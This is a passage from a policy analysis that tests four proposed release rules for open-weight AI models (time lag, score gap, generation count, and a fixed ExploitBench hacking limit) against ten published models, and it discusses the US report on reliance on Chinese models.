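The second developer in the lag model is a problem for all these proposals. If American companies hold back their weights while Chinese companies publish similar ones, the American companies lose customers without hindering attackers much. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, the Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, describe how far Chinese models have spread and compare this with the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace.

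Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because Beijing can't withdraw weights that Airbnb has already downloaded. But Beijing could restrict future versions, and a model may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss.

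The chairs found no American open model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want a national effort to build one and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American rule that kept open weights well behind the closed frontier would restrict the suppliers they hope to encourage.

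But an American company can compete with Chinese open models without publishing frontier models. On 3 December, Amazon Ergo was 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka used. Amazon could have closed that gap without releasing a model that scored higher on the index than those the public could already download. It would still have needed to check whether its model was ahead in individual skills, such as writing exploits.

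The chairs also make a security argument, citing Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3's exploits and saying that anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The lag had hardly changed, but models that far behind the frontier had become more dangerous.

Their example of harm is a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were not the best at hacking, even among open models. But criminals broke into banks long before they had AI, so the breaches are weak evidence of how much the model contributed.

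The same report also gives a reason to think that American restraint at the frontier can still delay Chinese developers. The chairs found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. If so, an American company that published its best weights would give Chinese developers those capabilities without their having to extract them.

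China's position could change too. President Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026 but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes reports that regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Beijing imposed such limits, American restraint would delay attackers for longer, and American companies that depend on Chinese models would have a more urgent problem.

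### Disagreements of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could measure whether small organisations repair more flaws after a strong open model appears, and whether attacks rise at the same time. They could also test whether safety findings from a small model hold for one 100 times larger, and measure how much Chinese developers slow down when they lose access to American models.

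People would still disagree about how much weight to give irreversible losses. Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so someone who compares only expected values would publish. Someone who gives irreversible losses extra weight might refuse while accepting the same numbers. If new tests raised the estimated chance to one in 100, the expected loss would be $50 billion and both would refuse.

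Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe, so a rule also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Under Brooks's rule, the public suffers the consequences when evidence of danger arrives late. If developers had to prove safety first, users would lose some harmless models and a few large companies would gain power over everyone else. No benchmark can measure how much that concentration of power matters compared with a small chance of catastrophe.

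The House chairs would prefer American companies to use an American open model over a Chinese one, even if the two have the same capabilities. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce dependence on China, but it does little to protect a hospital from a ransomware gang, because the gang can download either model.

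## Four release rules applied to the same models

The rules proposed for open weights can be tried on models that developers have already published. The trial below covers ten, dated between August 2025 and July 2026. Eight of them took the lead among open-weight models on Epoch AI's general index. The other two are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose dangerous skills testers have also examined. An open model may be released if:

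1. a closed model reached its score at least six months earlier;
2. it scores at least 8 points below the best released model;
3. it is at least one named generation behind the best released model; or
4. it stays below a fixed score on a test of hacking ability.

Each rule is tried separately. The first three are relative thresholds and the fourth is absolute. Rule 2 uses 8 points because that was the average gap between open and closed models in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate.

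The author calculated the lags, gaps and verdicts here from the scores in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, and they are not Epoch AI's findings. The table draws on test results that a regulator would not have had on each release day, and it leaves out models that developers kept private. It dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, although AISI expected the weights at the end of that month. The later date would not change the model's verdicts.

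### Verdicts on release day

Rule 3 has to be interpreted because Z.ai and OpenAI number their models differently. In this trial, an open model passes if it scores no higher than the predecessor of the leading closed model. The predecessor of GPT-5.4 was GPT-5.3 Codex if every new version starts a generation, or GPT-4.5 if only a change in the whole number does. The table shows both readings. For rules 1 and 2, "firm" marks a verdict that holds throughout the open model's 90% uncertainty interval.

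| Open model | Date | Score | Rule 1: lag in months | Rule 2: gap in points | Rule 3: every version | Rule 3: whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 Aug 2025 | 140.7 | 7.6, pass | 6.8, fail | Pass | Pass |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5, fail | 5.0, fail (firm) | Pass | Fail |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7, pass | 4.2, fail (firm) | Pass | Fail |
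| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5, pass | 6.6, fail | Fail | Fail |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7, fail | 6.9, fail | Pass | Fail |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6, fail | 7.7, fail | Pass | Fail |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0, fail | 7.6, fail | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5, pass | 12.5, pass (firm) | Pass | Fail |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9, pass (firm) | 10.5, pass (firm) | Pass | Pass |
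| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4, fail | 5.2, fail (firm) | Pass | Pass |

Rule 1 allows five of the ten models and rule 2 allows two. Rule 3 allows nine or three, depending on how the regulator counts generations. Only GLM-5.2 passes in every column.

A release verdict can change even if the model stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On 5 August 2025 the best released model was o3-pro, at 147.5, so gpt-oss was 6.8 points behind and failed rule 2. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and gpt-oss passed because the gap had grown to 9.3 points. Under the whole-number reading of rule 3, GPT-5's release moved gpt-oss from passing to failing, because the leader's predecessor was now GPT-4.5, which scored lower than gpt-oss, at 137.6.

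Rules 1 and 2 give different results for three models on their release days. DeepSeek V3.2 is a typical case. It passed rule 1 because OpenAI's o3 had reached its level seven and a half months earlier, but it failed rule 2 because the frontier had gained only 6 points since then. Kimi K2.6 failed both rules on 20 April 2026. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro widened Kimi K2.6's gap to the frontier to 10.7 points, so it passed rule 2 but still failed rule 1.

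### How long each rule would have delayed a release

A developer whose model fails a relative rule can wait and apply again. The next table gives the number of days until each model would have passed.

| Open model | Wait under rule 1 | Wait under rule 2 | Closed release that ended the wait under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 2 days | GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 17 days | 50 days | Gemini 3 Pro |
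| Kimi K2 Thinking | None | 35 days | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 10 days | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 days | 9 days | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 days | 16 days | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28 days | 3 days | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | None | – |
| GLM-5.2 | None | None | – |
| Kimi K3 | 51 days | Still failing on 1 September | – |

Rule 1 would have delayed five models by an average of 30 days and stopped none. This would have helped defenders only modestly, since users may take two months to install an update. Open models already trailed by four months or more, so a six-month rule would have delayed them by at most two more months.

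Under Rule 2, every wait ended when a closed developer released a better model. DeepSeek could not have known in September 2025 that it would have to wait for Google, or for how long. A closed developer could also prolong an open rival's wait by holding back its own next model. GLM-5.1 missed the 8-point gap by 0.3 points on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It would probably have passed if the regulator had counted restricted models such as Mythos Preview.

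### Months, points and generations

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year. The frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower rate. A regulator who wrote rule 2 in 2023 might have expected it to give defenders well over a year, but it would now give them about seven months.

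The points also have no direct meaning in terms of harm. Epoch AI calls a score on its index, taken alone, "an abstract number". The method behind it, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles CAISI's but adds a slope α for each benchmark. With capability C and difficulty D, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Eight points therefore multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 if the slope is 0.1 and by 11 if it is 0.3. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including chess puzzles, so a model can move closer to the frontier by improving at something harmless.

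The score gap between generations varies even more. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, and GPT-5.4, released 28 days later, scored 156.5. In the May version of the table, they scored 155.9 and 156.1. GPT-5.2 also came out 28 days after its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but scored 3.7 points higher. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5. The gap can also be negative, since GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

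Six of the ten verdicts under rule 3 depend on how the regulator reads version numbers. New names can also make it unclear which model counts as the predecessor. Claude Fable 5 had no earlier Fable model, so the trial treats Claude Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's previous generation, as its predecessor. Kimi K3 then passes by 0.4 points, but it could have failed if Anthropic had called Opus 4.8 "Claude 5".

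### Which verdicts survive the uncertainty

Only one of the ten verdicts under rule 1 is firm (GLM-5.2's pass), compared with five under rule 2. Rule 1 has fewer firm verdicts because five of its verdicts are decided by less than one point, while the intervals are usually three or four points wide. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 passes rule 1 because it scored 146.5 and the best closed model six months earlier had scored 147.1. But DeepSeek V3.2's interval runs from 144.8 to 147.7, which includes 147.1.

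This check varies only the open model's score. If the closed models' scores were also set to the least favourable values in their intervals, all 20 verdicts could change. This would be too pessimistic, because errors that affect both models in the same way partly cancel out. A proper calculation would need the resampled scores for each pair of models, as in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag.

Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI fits all models together, so a new result for one can slightly shift another's score. In Epoch AI's May table, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, which gave it a lag of eight months, so it passed rule 1. By September its score had risen by 0.9 points and its lag had fallen to 4.6 months, so it failed. It also fails in Epoch AI's data from an intermediate version, by 0.2 points. Of the seven models with scores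 in both May and September, only GLM-5.1 has a different result under rule 1, and none does under rule 2.

A regulator could decide in advance whether uncertainty counts for or against release. If a model had to pass rule 1 even at the top of its interval, only GLM-5.2 could have gone ahead on its release day. If passing at the bottom were enough, all ten models would have passed. The treatment of uncertainty therefore matters far more than whether the rule uses five months or six.

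### A fixed line for hacking

Rule 4 needs a test and a limit, each chosen for reasons that other people can check. ExploitBench is a reasonable choice of test because its task closely resembles the danger that Ament and colleagues demonstrated with Firefox. As CAISI describes it, the model receives a vulnerable copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Each of the 41 flaws has up to 16 markers of progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker wants. The score is the share of markers that the model captures.

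The limit should lie between a model that can do this and one that cannot. Mythos Preview, which has done it with Firefox fixes, scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never managed to run code of its choice. A limit of 40% is closer to the weaker model's score, which leaves some margin in case attackers have better tools. A regulator could have chosen this limit in late July 2026, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

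| Open model | ExploitBench score | Tester | Rule 4 | Rules 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI | Pass | Pass both |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | CAISI | Pass | Fail both |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai | Fail | Not in the September table |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score, but it would very probably pass. CAISI estimated its score at 32% on CTF-Archive, another CAISI test made up of 285 hacking puzzles, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2. The older models would probably pass too, though nobody has published the scores needed to confirm it.

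GLM-5.3 is the model that rule 4 stops but a relative rule would eventually allow. If a regulator had applied the six-month lag to ExploitBench scores instead of the general index, Z.ai could have published the weights on 7 October, 40 days later than it did, because Mythos Preview had passed GLM-5.3's level by 7 April. Those 40 days would not have closed the patch gap. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a version of Firefox that came out on 26 October. Waiting does not lower the model's ExploitBench score, and every later security fix creates another opportunity for an exploit.

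Kimi K3 is the reverse case. It fails rules 1 and 2 because it was close to the general frontier, but it comfortably passes rule 4. That pass offers limited reassurance, because Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and ExploitBench tests neither that skill nor biology. A relative rule at least delays a model that is unusually strong overall, including in ways nobody has thought to test.

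The verdicts under rule 4 depend much less on measurement error. GLM-5.2 is 18.6 points below the limit, and the standard error of its score is 0.9 points. Any limit between 33% and 54% would give the same three verdicts. Differences between testers matter a little more. Z.ai measured GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, three points above CAISI's figure, and Opus 4.8 at exactly 40.0%, compared with CAISI's 38.1%.

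Another test could produce a different ranking. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on CTF-Archive, with 70.5% to 65.6%. A limit of 50% on ExploitBench would stop only Mythos Preview, while a limit of 68% on CTF-Archive would stop only GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's cyber index reduces this problem by combining about fifteen benchmarks, but the result is another abstract scale. AISI instead estimates how long each task would take a human expert. Hours are easier to interpret, although AISI warns that they are an inexact predictor of performance because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly.

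Cyber scores can also go out of date. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive software undid the ranking in one published threat index, which also left out Astra. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that today's advanced capability may become a routine defensive practice. A regulator should therefore be able to raise the limit, preferably for a stated reason. For instance, the 40% limit would be too strict if browser makers could get every fix to users before an attacker could exploit the flaw.

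### Relative position for testing, a fixed line for release

A combined rule uses a model's position relative to others to determine whether its developer must test it before release, and an absolute limit of 40% to determine whether the developer may publish the weights. The 1995 method for supercomputers also used both a relative and an absolute bound.

It would be a mistake to use distance from the closed frontier to decide which models must take the test, because GLM-5.2 would be exempt. If every model that failed rule 2 had to take the test, eight of the ten would take it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 would not. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on the index at the time, and it was far behind the closed frontier only because closed models had jumped ahead. Within 59 days Z.ai had turned it into GLM-5.3.

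The best open-weight model already available is a better reference point, because a new model that beats it gives the public a capability it didn't have. The trigger for testing can use the top of the new model's 90% interval to allow for uncertainty. At least 19 models in the September table dated August 2025 or later had open weights. This trigger would have sent ten of them for testing, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and exempted nine. A body such as CAISI could manage ten full tests in a year.

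Only two of those ten models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, have published ExploitBench scores. Both scores are below 40%, so the developers could have released the weights as soon as the tests were finished. GLM-5.3 is not in the table, but a sensible rule would also cover it by requiring a new test whenever a developer improves a model that it has already had to test. Z.ai had a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 during its two-week pause in August, so under the combined rule it would have had to keep the weights private.

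On these models, the combined rule does better than the six-month rule. It releases Kimi K3, which the six-month rule delays, and stops GLM-5.3, which the six-month rule would have allowed in October. However, the test has only three scored models, and the author chose the 40% limit knowing what GLM-5.3 would later do. The result also covers only hacking, and a developer in a country without the rule could still publish an equivalent model.

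The trigger can also miss a model that trails on general capability but leads in a dangerous skill. It exempts gpt-oss-120b, whose general score was clearly below that of the best open model of the time. Yet OpenAI's worst-case study found that a retrained gpt-oss was well ahead of three open rivals at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. A regulator could add a short screening test for each dangerous skill and require the full test for any model that leads in one of them.

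Later training is harder to allow for. Z.ai raised its model's ExploitBench score by 30 points between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. If a regulator treated GLM-5.3's 54.4% as the dangerous level and subtracted 30 points for future improvements, the limit would be 24.4%. Kimi K3 would fail. GLM-5.2 would pass on CAISI's measurement but fail on Z.ai's, which is exactly 24.4% because the 30-point gain was measured from that score. Few downloaders could match Z.ai's training, so a 30-point allowance may be too cautious for most models. But with no allowance, the regulator would treat GLM-5.2 as safe two months before Z.ai showed that further training could bring it to the dangerous level.
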